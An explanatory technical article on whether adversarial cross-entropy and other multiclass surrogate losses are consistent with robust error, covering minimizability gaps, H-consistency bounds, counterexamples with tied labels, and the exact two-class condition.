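# Consistency of adversarial cross-entropy and other multiclass adversarial losses

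## What does it mean for a loss to be consistent when inputs can be perturbed?

Adversarial training is one of the most widely used methods for making a classifier resist small input changes chosen to cause a mistake. For example, a neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that a person can't tell apart from the original. For each training image, adversarial training searches for the nearby version with the highest training loss, usually cross-entropy, and then adjusts the network to lower the loss there. Users of the classifier, however, care about the share of images that have some misclassified version nearby. A training loss is consistent, roughly, if driving its average to the minimum also drives that share to its minimum.

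### Scores, cross-entropy and the zero-one loss

For an input x, a classifier h gives each of n possible labels y a score h(x, y) and predicts the label with the highest score. The margin on an example (x, y) is the score of the true label y minus the highest other score. A margin of zero or less counts as an error. The zero-one loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and its average over the data is the error rate.

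Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss. The zero-one loss offers no such direction. As Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, points out, its derivative is zero wherever it exists, because a tiny change in the scores almost never flips a prediction. Minimising it directly is also computationally hard. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, one that is easier to minimise, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. The softmax function first turns the scores into probabilities:

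softmax(x, y) = exp(h(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(h(x, y′))

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that falls on the true label. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, also write it as

ℓ(h, x, y) = log Σ_y′ exp(h(x, y′) − h(x, y)),

where one can see that only differences between scores matter. With three labels and scores 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first label is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

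The cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69, on every error, because the sum inside the logarithm then has two terms of size 1 or more (one for the true label and one for a rival that scores at least as high). So the error rate is never more than the average cross-entropy divided by log 2. This bound helps when the average can get close to zero, but often it can't. If the same picture could show a husky or a wolf, the average cross-entropy has a floor well above zero, and the bound doesn't determine whether a classifier near that floor makes as few mistakes as possible. If the loss is consistent, the error rate approaches its minimum as the average loss approaches its floor.

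### Adding the adversary

An adversary can now replace x with any input x′ satisfying ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ, where γ is the perturbation radius and ‖·‖ is a chosen norm, a way of measuring distance. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, γ is 8/255 in the maximum norm, so the adversary may change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

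The adversarial zero-one loss is 1 if some x′ within γ of x has a margin of zero or less, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the robust error. An adversarial Bayes classifier attains the lowest possible robust error on a given distribution. If that lowest error is zero, the data are robustly separable, and the problem is "realizable" in the papers' terminology.

Authors treat ties differently. Zhong (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, counts a zero margin as an error under attack, while Mao and colleagues break ties in favour of the label with the highest index. A classifier that gives every label the same score everywhere is wrong on every example under the first convention, but right on all examples of one class under the second. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, warn that such small changes of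 definition can make results in this area inaccurate. In the results below, a tie counts as an error unless stated otherwise.

Minimising the adversarial zero-one loss is NP-hard for most families of classifiers, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, so training again needs a stand-in. The adversarial surrogate is the largest value that an ordinary surrogate takes within γ of the input. Built from cross-entropy, it gives adversarial cross-entropy, and adversarial training is the attempt to solve

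min_h E_(x, y) [ max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ} log Σ_y′ exp(h(x′, y′) − h(x′, y)) ],

where E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. Mao and colleagues, for instance, take ten gradient steps uphill from a random starting point inside the allowed region and train on the input they arrive at. Consistency results assume the exact maximum, so they concern the objective and leave the quality of this search aside.

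Some papers use the phrase "adversarial surrogate loss" for an unrelated game. In *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018), for example, the adversary chooses a distribution over labels and does not perturb the inputs.

### Consistency, H-consistency and bounds

R_γ(h) denotes the robust error of h, and R̃(h) denotes its surrogate risk, which is the average of the adversarial surrogate loss. A star marks the lowest value attainable over all measurable functions, which include practically any function one could write down. The surrogate is consistent for a distribution if R_γ(hₙ) tends to R_γ\* for every sequence of functions h₁, h₂, … whose surrogate risk R̃(hₙ) tends to R̃\*. It is consistent without qualification if this holds for every distribution.

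The definition uses sequences because a minimiser may not exist. If an input always has the same label, cross-entropy approaches zero as the score gap grows but never reaches it. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) shows that, for two classes and no adversary, comparing minimisers (with infinite scores allowed) gives the same answer as comparing sequences. With an adversary, the two can give different answers. A function that minimises the surrogate risk may also minimise the robust error, while some sequence of functions approaches the same minimum surrogate risk but keeps a high robust error throughout.

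In practice, a learner picks from a hypothesis set H, such as linear models or the networks of one architecture, rather than from all measurable functions. H-consistency is the same implication with the sequence and both lowest values taken within H. In general, neither H-consistency nor consistency over all measurable functions implies the other. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which some losses that are H-consistent, but not consistent over all functions, did significantly better than a loss that is consistent over all functions.

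Both properties describe limits, and a trained network is never at the limit. An H-consistency bound covers the distance that remains:

R_γ(h) − R_γ\*(H) ≤ f( R̃(h) − R̃\*(H) ) for every h in H,

with f non-decreasing. If f(t) = √(2t), for example, then a surrogate risk within 0.02 of its minimum guarantees a robust error within 0.2 of its own. To bring the guarantee down to 0.02, the surrogate has to come within 0.0002. When f is continuous at zero and f(0) = 0, the bound implies H-consistency for every distribution it covers. The converse fails, since a consistent loss may converge as slowly as one likes. Frank proves inequalities of this kind for two classes and all measurable functions, under the name of surrogate risk bounds.

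### Conditional risk and calibration

Proofs of consistency without an adversary work one input at a time. Fix x and let p(y | x) be the probability of label y there. The conditional risk is the expected loss at that input,

C(h, x) = Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(h, x, y),

and the ordinary risk R(h) is the average of C(h, x) over x. Suppose the label probabilities at x are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lowest conditional zero-one risk is 0.5, which one gets by predicting the first label. The lowest conditional cross-entropy is about 1.03, the entropy of the three probabilities, and a classifier attains it when its softmax outputs equal them. The first label then has the highest score, so at this input the best scores for cross-entropy also give the best prediction.

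Calibration extends this observation from exact minimisers to near-minimisers. A surrogate is calibrated if, at each input, any prediction whose conditional surrogate risk is close enough to the lowest possible value also has a conditional zero-one risk close to its lowest possible value. This amounts to consistency when all the data share a single input.

To get from single inputs to a whole distribution one needs one more quantity, the minimizability gap:

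M(H) = R\*(H) − E_x[ inf_{h in H} C(h, x) ].

The first term is the best risk that one function can achieve across all inputs. In the second term a fresh function may serve each input, so the gap is never negative. Subtracting and rearranging shows why it matters. The average over x of the conditional excess, meaning C(h, x) minus its lowest value at x, equals

( R(h) − R\*(H) ) + M(H).

If the gap is zero, the average conditional excess goes to zero as the risk approaches its minimum. The fraction of inputs where the excess is not small then also goes to zero. Calibration applies to the rest, so the loss is consistent.

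For ordinary losses and all measurable functions, the gap is zero. Mao and colleagues, who credit the result to Steinwart (2007), state the condition that the loss at x must depend only on the scores at x. One can then choose the best scores at each input separately and combine them into a single function. Meunier and colleagues explain that this is why calibration and consistency are equivalent in ordinary classification over all measurable functions. For a smaller H, such as linear models, the gap can be positive even without an adversary, because one cannot choose a linear function's values freely at every input.

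### Where the argument breaks under attack

The adversarial loss at x depends on the scores at every point in the ball of radius γ around x. The losses at two inputs within 2γ of each other therefore depend on some of the same scores, so scores chosen to minimize the loss at each input separately can't always be combined into one function.

The minimizability gap of the adversarial zero-one loss can be positive even with only two points on a line. Suppose half the data is at 0 with label 1 and the other half is at 1 with label 2, and let γ be 0.6. The adversary can move the first point anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, and the second anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6. The best conditional risk is zero at each point, because a classifier can predict that point's label throughout its interval. But the intervals overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. Whatever label a classifier predicts at 0.5, it is wrong for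 at least one of the two points, and the adversary can move that point there. The robust error is therefore at least 1/2 for every classifier, and a classifier that always predicts label 1 attains 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. If γ were 0.4, the intervals would be disjoint, a threshold at 0.5 would classify both points robustly, and the gap would be zero.

The general pattern is the same. Meunier and colleagues prove that, for two classes, the lowest conditional risk at a single input does not change when an adversary appears, because a function that is constant over the ball leaves the adversary nothing to exploit. Only the first term of the gap grows. For the adversarial zero-one loss with two classes and all measurable functions, Zhong gives the gap as

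M = R_γ\* − E_x[ min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) ],

where η(x) is the probability of the first class at x. The second term is the lowest error rate without an adversary, so the gap is the number of unavoidable mistakes, as a share of the data, that the adversary adds. Zhong notes that it is in general strictly positive.

Adversarial cross-entropy runs into the same obstacle. In the two-point example, let d be the score of label 1 minus the score of label 2 at the shared input 0.5. The adversary can move either point there, so the two losses are at least log(1 + exp(−d)) and log(1 + exp(d)). Their average is never below log 2, whatever d is, and equal scores everywhere attain log 2. Yet at each point alone the loss can come as close to zero as one likes. The gap is therefore log 2, and by the identity above the average conditional excess of any classifier is at least that large. Calibration is a statement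 about inputs where this excess is small, and no classifier makes it small at both points. It gives no information about which of the classifiers near the minimum have a low robust error. (That adversarial cross-entropy does fail on some distributions takes a separate argument.)

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) carried out the first calibration analysis of the adversarial zero-one loss, for linear models and two classes. They found calibrated non-convex losses and concluded that these were also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues refuted this by showing that, for linear models with weights of length one, no continuous loss of the margin is H-consistent for every distribution, whether or not it is calibrated. Taking the worst case over the ball does not help, since for these models it only lowers the margin by γ.

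They also tested this numerically, with data spread evenly around the unit circle, noisy labels in one quadrant and γ = √2/2. The best linear classifier has a robust error of 0.500. Minimising the ramp loss, which is calibrated, gave an error of 0.526, and the hinge loss, which is not calibrated, gave a nearly identical classifier. The gap is modest, but the risks were averaged over ten million samples, so more data would not remove it.

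Another experiment by Awasthi and colleagues isolates the role of the gap. The data lie on two line segments that a linear model can separate robustly at γ = 0.1, so zero robust error is possible. Training with the ramp loss gave a robust error of 0.078, while training with a loss built from the ρ-margin function gave zero. This function, Φ_ρ, is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of ρ or more, and linear in between; here ρ was larger than γ. Both losses are calibrated, but the second is non-negative and its lowest risk over the linear models is zero, so it has no gap. Linear models can have gaps even without an adversary, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the attack from that of the small hypothesis set. The two-point example separates them because it allows every function.

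With two classes and all measurable functions, a loss is consistent, under mild regularity conditions, exactly when it is calibrated. Meunier and colleagues found the condition for calibration, and Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that the same condition characterizes consistency. Their proof first had to move the data to where an optimal adversary would put them, where the input-by-input comparison works again.

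H-consistency bounds inherit the gap as well. Zhong derives them by comparing conditional excesses at each input through a concave function Γ and then averaging. With e for the excess surrogate risk, R̃(h) − R̃\*(H), the result is

R_γ(h) ≤ R_γ\*(H) + Γ( e + M̃(H) ) − M_γ(H),

with M̃ the gap of the surrogate and M_γ that of the adversarial zero-one loss. If both gaps are zero and Γ(0) = 0, this is a bound of the plain form. Otherwise a remainder can survive. With Γ(t) = t, a surrogate gap of 0.7 and a zero-one gap of 0.5, a classifier that minimises the surrogate perfectly could still have a robust error 0.2 above the best in H.

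## What guarantees do multiclass losses have without an adversary?

Without an adversary, both gaps in the last inequality are zero for most common losses over all measurable functions. The guarantee then depends only on Γ, which gives the largest excess error possible for a given excess loss. Γ depends on how the loss combines n scores into one number.

### Four families of losses

Three of the four common families start from a non-negative, non-increasing auxiliary function Φ. *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) studies four choices of Φ: the hinge max{0, 1 − t}, its square, the exponential exp(−t), and the ρ-margin function, which is the only non-convex one.

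Max losses, in the style of Crammer and Singer (2001), apply Φ to the margin:

max_{y′ ≠ y} Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)).

Sum losses, after Weston and Watkins (1998), penalise every rival label and not just the strongest:

Σ_{y′ ≠ y} Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)).

Constrained losses, after Lee, Lin and Wahba (2004), penalise the scores of the wrong labels directly:

Σ_{y′ ≠ y} Φ(−h(x, y′)), where Σ_y h(x, y) = 0.

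This formula omits the true label's score, but the scores sum to zero, so lowering the wrong labels' scores raises the true label's score.

Cross-entropy belongs to none of these three families. Mao and colleagues therefore define comp-sum losses, which apply a concave function to a sum of exponentials:

Φ^τ( Σ_{y′ ≠ y} exp(h(x, y′) − h(x, y)) ),

with Φ^τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1) / (1 − τ) for τ ≠ 1, and log(1 + u) for τ = 1. The slope of Φ^τ is (1 + u)^(−τ). It equals 1 at u = 0 for every τ, and it falls faster for larger τ. If q is the softmax probability of the true label, then 1 + u = 1/q, and the familiar losses follow:

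- τ = 0 gives 1/q − 1, the sum-exponential loss, which is also a sum loss.
- τ = 1 gives −log q, cross-entropy.
- 1 < τ < 2 gives (1 − q^(τ−1)) / (τ − 1), generalized cross-entropy.
- τ = 2 gives 1 − q, the mean absolute error.

Take the scores 1, 0 and −1, which sum to zero as the constrained loss requires. The losses are:

| Loss | First label is true | Third label is true |
|---|---|---|
| Max, hinge | 0 | 3 |
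| Sum, hinge | 0 | 5 |
| Constrained, hinge | 1 | 3 |
| Comp-sum, τ = 0 | 0.50 | 10.11 |
| Comp-sum, τ = 1 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Comp-sum, τ = 1.5 | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| Comp-sum, τ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The constrained hinge loss is still 1 when the first label is true, because it reaches zero only when every wrong label's score is −1 or lower. Among the comp-sum losses, τ mostly affects how large the loss is for a bad mistake. For τ above 1, the loss never exceeds 1/(τ − 1), which is 2 at τ = 1.5 and 1 at τ = 2.

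### The bound for comp-sum losses

The bound of Mao and colleagues requires H to be symmetric and complete. H is symmetric if each label's scoring function can be chosen separately from the same set of functions. It is complete if, at every input, each label's score can take any real value. Linear models with unrestricted bias terms satisfy both conditions. Ties between scores go to the label with the highest index.

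Write R₀(h) for the ordinary error rate, L_τ(h) for the average comp-sum loss, and M₀ and M_τ for their minimizability gaps. For every h in H and every distribution,

R₀(h) − R₀\*(H) ≤ Γ_τ( L_τ(h) − L_τ\*(H) + M_τ(H) ) − M₀(H).

The exact Γ_τ is the inverse of a somewhat long expression, but simple functions bound it from above:

| τ | Γ_τ(t) is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ τ < 1 | √(2^τ (2 − τ) t) |
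| 1 ≤ τ < 2 | √(2 n^(τ−1) t) |
| τ ≥ 2 | (τ − 1) n^(τ−1) t |

For cross-entropy this is √(2t), whatever the number of classes, so with zero gaps the earlier example applies: an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of at most 0.2. (The exact Γ₁ gives 0.199, so the simplification costs almost nothing here.)

Above τ = 1, the bound depends on the number of classes. At τ = 1.5, the same excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of 0.36 with ten classes and 0.63 with a hundred. For the mean absolute error, the bound is n·t, which gives 0.2 with ten classes and 2 with a hundred. The latter is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound n·t is smaller than √(2t) only when t is below 2/n², or 0.0002 for a hundred classes. This comparison is rough because the losses have different scales, and an excess of 0.02 may be much easier to reach for one than for another.

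The square root also affects how much data one needs. Mao and colleagues combine their bound with a standard estimate of how far the loss minimiser on m training examples can be from the best in H. If that distance shrinks like 1/√m, the bound for cross-entropy shrinks only like m^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the classifier predicts ŷ at an input x, but another label, y_max, is more probable. The excess error at x is then β = p(y_max | x) − p(ŷ | x), and the proof requires a lower bound on the excess loss.

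Mao and colleagues compare h with classifiers that differ from it only in the scores of ŷ and y_max, chosen so that the sum of the exponentials of all scores stays the same. In terms of softmax probabilities, they move some probability between these two labels and leave the others alone. The loss on every other label is then unchanged, and only one number remains to optimise, namely how much to move. Whatever improvement this achieves is a lower bound on the excess loss of h. Taking the smallest such improvement over all possible scores, and over all label probabilities with the same β, gives a function T_τ(β) whose inverse is Γ_τ. For cross-entropy,

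T₁(β) = (1 + β)/2 · log(1 + β) + (1 − β)/2 · log(1 − β) ≥ β²/2.

Since T_τ is convex, Jensen's inequality carries the result from single inputs to the average.

If the label probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the classifier predicts the second label, then β = 0.2. The lowest cross-entropy compatible with this prediction comes from softmax outputs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with the tie going to the second label. The excess loss is 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.025, which is slightly more than T₁(0.2) ≈ 0.020, so the inequality holds.

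The bound can hold with equality when two labels share all the probability. With probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and softmax outputs of 1/2 each, the excess error is again 0.2 and the excess loss is exactly T₁(0.2). Mao and colleagues use this construction for every β and every τ from 0 to 1 to show that their bound is tight, meaning that no smaller Γ_τ could hold for all distributions. Zhong notes that the bound may still be loose on a particular distribution.

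The square root comes from the smoothness of the loss. Near a tie, moving the scores by a small amount δ lowers the loss by a term proportional to βδ and raises it by a term proportional to δ². The best δ is therefore proportional to β, and the net reduction is proportional to β². *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) establishes this square-root rate for smooth comp-sum losses in general. Zhong states the conditions in terms of the loss as a function of the softmax probability q. The function must be convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a negative first derivative and a positive second derivative up to q = 1/2. The mean absolute error is linear in q, so it does not meet these conditions. More recently, *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses with linear rates.

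For the mean absolute error, the factor n follows directly from the excess loss at x, which is the sum over labels y of (p(y_max | x) − p(y | x)) times the softmax probability of y. The term for ŷ alone is β times the largest softmax probability, which is at least 1/n, so the excess loss is at least β/n.

That factor can't be dropped. Suppose nine of ten labels each have probability 0.101, the last has probability 0.091, all scores are equal, and the tie goes to the last label. The excess error is then 0.01. The loss is 0.9 and its lowest value is 0.899, so the excess loss is 0.001, a tenth of the excess error.

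### The hinge loss in a sum and under a constraint

For the other families, whether any guarantee exists can depend on Φ. Awasthi and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, no max loss with a convex Φ has a useful bound, because any function f that satisfies the inequality for all distributions must be at least 1/2 everywhere, even at an excess loss of zero.

At a given input, at most one label can have a positive margin. If that margin is m, every other label has a margin of −m or less. If the leading label has probability p, the conditional risk is therefore at least p·Φ(m) + (1 − p)·Φ(−m). By convexity this is at least Φ((2p − 1)m), which is no smaller than Φ(0) when p is 1/2 or less. So if no label has a probability above 1/2, giving every label the same score is optimal. Suppose the first two labels have probability 1/2 each and the third has probability zero. With equal scores,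 the tie goes to the third label, which is always wrong, while the lowest possible error is 1/2. This can't happen with two classes, because the more probable label has a probability above 1/2 unless the two are equally likely.

Sum losses avoid this problem for some choices of Φ, but not for the hinge. Here Awasthi and colleagues show that f must be at least 1/6. Consider label probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6:

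- Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give hinge sums of 0, 2 and 5 for the three possible true labels, and an average of 1.5.
- Scores of 1, 1 and 0 give hinge sums of 1, 1 and 4, and the average is again 1.5.

No scores give a loss below 1.5, so both choices are optimal. But the second choice leaves a tie that goes to the second label, so the classifier is wrong 2/3 of the time instead of 1/2. The second choice therefore has zero excess loss but an excess error of 1/6.

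Under the zero-sum constraint, the same hinge function gives a linear bound with a factor of 1. For the probabilities just used, the best scores are 2, −1 and −1, with a conditional risk of 1.5. The best scores that predict the second label are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, with a risk of 1.75. The excess loss of 0.25 is larger than the excess error of 1/6. In general, the excess loss is at least the sum over labels of (p(y_max | x) − p(y | x)) · max{0, 1 + h(x, y)}. The predicted label has the highest of n scores that sum to zero, so its score can't be negative, and its term alone is at least β.

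Awasthi and colleagues obtain the following bounds for symmetric and complete H, where t is the excess loss and the gaps are zero:

| Φ | Max loss | Sum loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no useful bound | no useful bound | t |
| Squared hinge | no useful bound | √t | √t |
| Exponential | no useful bound | √(2t) | √(2t) |
| ρ-margin | t | t | t |

The negative results in the first column concern arbitrary distributions. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if some classifier in H labels the data perfectly, every max loss whose Φ tends to zero for large margins, including the hinge, has a linear bound. The ρ-margin function has a linear bound in every family without this assumption, but it is not convex. It is also flat wherever the margin is negative, so the gradient is zero on a badly misclassified example and gradient descent can't use it to improve the classifier.

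### Hypothesis sets with bounded scores

Completeness excludes many models that people train. If a linear model has weights of length at most W and bias terms of size at most B, its scores at x can't exceed W‖x‖ + B. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, similarly limits the scores of neural networks. Zheng and colleagues (2023) proved a bound for cross-entropy with bounded linear models on some distributions, but Zhong shows that on those distributions their bound reduces to the one for all measurable functions.

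Zhong's own extension covers sets in which each score can take any value between −Λ(x) and Λ(x). Let Λ be the smallest value of Λ(x). The bound for cross-entropy uses

s_max = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2Λ)) and s_min = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(2Λ)),

the largest and smallest softmax probabilities that scores of size Λ can produce. With r = (s_max − s_min) / (s_max + s_min), the simplified bound is √(2t) for t up to r²/2 and 2t/r beyond that. With two classes and Λ = 0.1, r is about 0.1. The exact version of the bound then allows an excess error of 0.25 for an excess loss of 0.02, instead of 0.2. As Λ grows, r approaches 1 and the square-root part covers every case in which the bound says anything.

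Zhong states this theorem for any number of classes and any distribution, but a three-class example contradicts it. Let all the data sit at one input, with label probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and let the scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. No softmax probability can then exceed 0.38. Raising a label's score lowers the cross-entropy as long as the label's softmax probability is below its true probability, so the minimiser sets the first two scores to 0.1 and the third to −0.1. The excess loss and both gaps are zero, but the tie goes to the second label, so the excess error is 0.2. With three or more classes and tightly bounded scores, cross-entropy can therefore lack any useful guarantee of this kind. The problem doesn't arise with two classes, because the more probable label can always have the higher score, and there the theorem agrees with an earlier bound for binary classification.

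### Accuracy for different values of τ

For a restricted H, the size of the gap M_τ matters as well as Γ_τ. Mao and colleagues show that when every input has one certain label and the scores range over [−Λ, Λ], the gap is at most Φ^τ(A) − Φ^τ(B). Here A is the lowest average sum-exponential loss in H, and B = (n − 1) exp(−2Λ) is the lowest value of that loss at a single input. This bound shrinks as τ grows because Φ^τ becomes flatter. With A = 3 and B = 0.1, it is 2.9 at τ = 0, 1.29 at τ = 1 and 0.66 at τ = 2.

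They then trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, with five values of τ on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Training ran for 200 epochs, and they picked the best of three initial learning rates (0.01, 0.1 and 1) for each loss. The test accuracies, in per cent and averaged over three runs, were:

| τ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.37 | 90.28 | 92.59 | 92.03 | 90.35 |
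| CIFAR-100 | 57.87 | 65.52 | 70.93 | 69.87 | 8.99 |

Cross-entropy came first on both datasets. Mao and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy from τ = 0 to τ = 1 to the shrinking gap, since all three losses in that range have a square-root bound. Beyond τ = 1 the gap should keep shrinking, but the factor n^(τ−1) loosens the bound, and this factor is larger for a hundred classes than for ten. They add that the mean absolute error is hard to optimise with deep networks.

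The ordering fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The argument compares upper bounds on the gaps, and the gaps could be ordered differently. Differences in how easily the losses can be optimised may also explain much of the pattern. The gradient of a comp-sum loss equals the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by q^(τ−1). Early in training on a hundred classes, q is around 0.01, so gradients are about a hundred times smaller for the mean absolute error than for cross-entropy, and about a hundred times larger for the sum-exponential loss. An accuracy of 8.99%, where guessing would give 1%, suggests that the network never got close to the minimum of its loss, and the bounds guarantee very little that far from the minimum.

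## Is adversarially trained cross-entropy consistent for every distribution?

Adversarially trained cross-entropy is not consistent for every distribution. On some distributions, classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the minimum adversarial cross-entropy even though an adversary can make them misclassify every example. A distribution with a single input is enough to show this, for any number of classes.

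### One input with tied labels

Suppose all the data lie at the point 0 on a line, each of the n labels has probability 1/n there, and γ is any positive radius.

The lowest robust error is 1 − 1/n. Even if the adversary leaves the input unchanged, a classifier predicts only one label for it and is wrong on the others. A classifier attains this error if, at every point, it gives label 1 a score of 1 and every other label a score of 0. Label 1 must score strictly higher than the others because ties count as errors, so giving all labels equal scores would result in a robust error of 1.

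The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is log n. The softmax probabilities at 0 sum to one, so the average of their negative logarithms is at least log n, and an attack cannot lower the loss. Giving all classes the same score at every point attains this value.

For a small positive number a, let the classifier h_a give the score a to label 1 at the point 0 and to label 2 at every other point. All other scores are zero.

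- If the true label is 1, the adversary moves the input slightly, and label 2 is ahead.
- If the true label is anything else, the adversary leaves the input where it is, and label 1 is ahead.

The robust error is therefore 1, however small a is. In both cases the true label has a score of 0 and one rival has a score of a, which gives a loss of log(n − 1 + exp(a)). No other attack gives a higher loss, so this is the adversarial cross-entropy of h_a. It tends to log n as a tends to zero:

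| a | Cross-entropy, n = 2 | Robust error, n = 2 | Cross-entropy, n = 10 | Robust error, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 1 | 2.461 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.744 | 1 | 2.313 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.698 | 1 | 2.304 | 1 |
| Lowest possible | 0.693 | 0.5 | 2.303 | 0.9 |

Without an adversary, h_a would not increase the error, because every prediction is wrong equally often when all labels are equally likely. Under attack, the same label must have the highest score throughout the ball. But cross-entropy is continuous in the scores, so when all scores are close to zero, changing which label has the highest score hardly changes the loss.

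All the data here share one input, so both minimizability gaps are zero, unlike in the earlier two-point example. Consistency fails because adversarial cross-entropy is not calibrated.

The failure also occurs with linear models, which don't have the sudden jump in h_a. Suppose label 1 has the score ax/γ, label 2 has the score −ax/γ, and every other label has a score of zero. Label 1 is then ahead at γ and label 2 at −γ, so every label is wrong at at least one end of the interval. The loss is never more than log(1 + (n − 2)exp(a) + exp(2a)), which again tends to log n as a → 0.

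The data also do not have to sit at one point. Frank and Niles-Weed spread two equally likely classes evenly over a ball and let γ be twice the ball's radius, so that the adversary can move any input to any other. Frank uses a γ equal to the radius, which is enough because the adversary can then move every input to the centre, where the prediction differs from the one made everywhere else.

A near-tie between labels causes almost the same problem as an exact tie. Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 at a single input. Adversarial cross-entropy is consistent on this distribution, and its minimum is 0.6929. But the loss of h_a approaches 0.6931, even though h_a has a robust error of 1 and the lowest possible is 0.49. To rule out such classifiers, training would have to bring the loss within about 0.0002 of its minimum.

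### Ties that the adversary creates

Ambiguous labels aren't necessary either. In the earlier two-point example (label 1 at 0, label 2 at 1, γ = 0.6), each input has one certain label, but the adversary can move both inputs into the same interval. The lowest robust error is therefore 1/2, and the lowest adversarial cross-entropy is log 2.

Suppose a classifier predicts label 1 to the left of 0.5 and label 2 from 0.5 on, and the predicted label's score always exceeds the other's by a. This classifier is always right without an attack but always wrong under attack, because the adversary can move the first input to 0.6 and the second to 0.4. Its adversarial cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(a)), which matches the table's values for n = 2 and tends to log 2 as a tends to 0.

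A classifier that always predicts label 1 with a lead of a also has a loss that approaches log 2, but its robust error is only 1/2. So a loss close to the minimum doesn't distinguish these two classifiers. The threshold classifier could also be very confident outside the overlap, because its leads only have to be small between 0.4 and 0.6, where no classifier can be correct for both inputs.

### The exact condition for two classes

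With two classes, only the score of label 1 minus the score of label 2 matters. Call this difference s. A margin loss is φ(s) when label 1 is true and φ(−s) when label 2 is true. Cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)).

Meunier and colleagues prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated under attack. Since calibration is necessary for consistency, no convex margin loss is consistent either. The argument concerns the conditional risk at an even label split,

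½φ(s) + ½φ(−s).

If φ is convex, this is never less than φ(0), so a score of zero is a minimiser. In the tied-label example with two classes, the adversarial risk of h_a is φ(−a), which tends to φ(0) as a tends to 0 because φ is continuous. The surrogate risk of h_a therefore approaches its lowest value, even though every h_a has a robust error of 1.

According to Frank and Niles-Weed, nothing else can go wrong with two classes. They assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to zero for large margins. Over all measurable functions, such a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when

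inf_s [ ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ] < φ(0).

For the logistic loss, the left side is the infimum of ½ log(2 + exp(s) + exp(−s)) over s. The sum exp(s) + exp(−s) is smallest at s = 0, where it equals 2, so the infimum is ½ log 4 = log 2. This equals φ(0), so the condition fails. For the ρ-margin function, s = ρ gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 1/2, which is less than φ(0) = 1, so the condition holds.

One can check other losses in the same way:

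| Two-class loss | φ(0) | Lowest risk at an even split | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| Generalized cross-entropy, τ = 1.5 | 0.586 | 0.586 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(t)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(t − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| Comp-sum, τ = 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | yes |
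| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

Giving up convexity isn't enough for consistency, as the sigmoid shows. Its values at s and −s add up to 1, so when both classes are equally likely, every score, including zero, gives the same risk. Meunier and colleagues rule out the ramp loss for the same reason. (A ramp loss can still be calibrated for the linear models in the earlier experiments, because their weights have length one and so their scores can't stay close to zero throughout a ball.) Shifting the sigmoid to the right raises the loss at zero and removes the problem. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that such shifted losses are consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed it.

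With two classes, the mean absolute error (τ = 2) becomes the sigmoid loss. Comp-sum losses with τ up to 2 fail the condition, including all five that Mao and colleagues trained without an adversary, while those with τ above 2 meet it. Let q be the softmax probability of label 1. For τ above 1, the risk at an even split is lowest where q^(τ−1) + (1 − q)^(τ−1) is highest. This is at q = 1/2 for τ between 1 and 2, where the scores are tied, and at q = 0 or q = 1 for τ above 2, where one label is far ahead. However, a larger τ makes the gradient smaller on badly misclassified examples.

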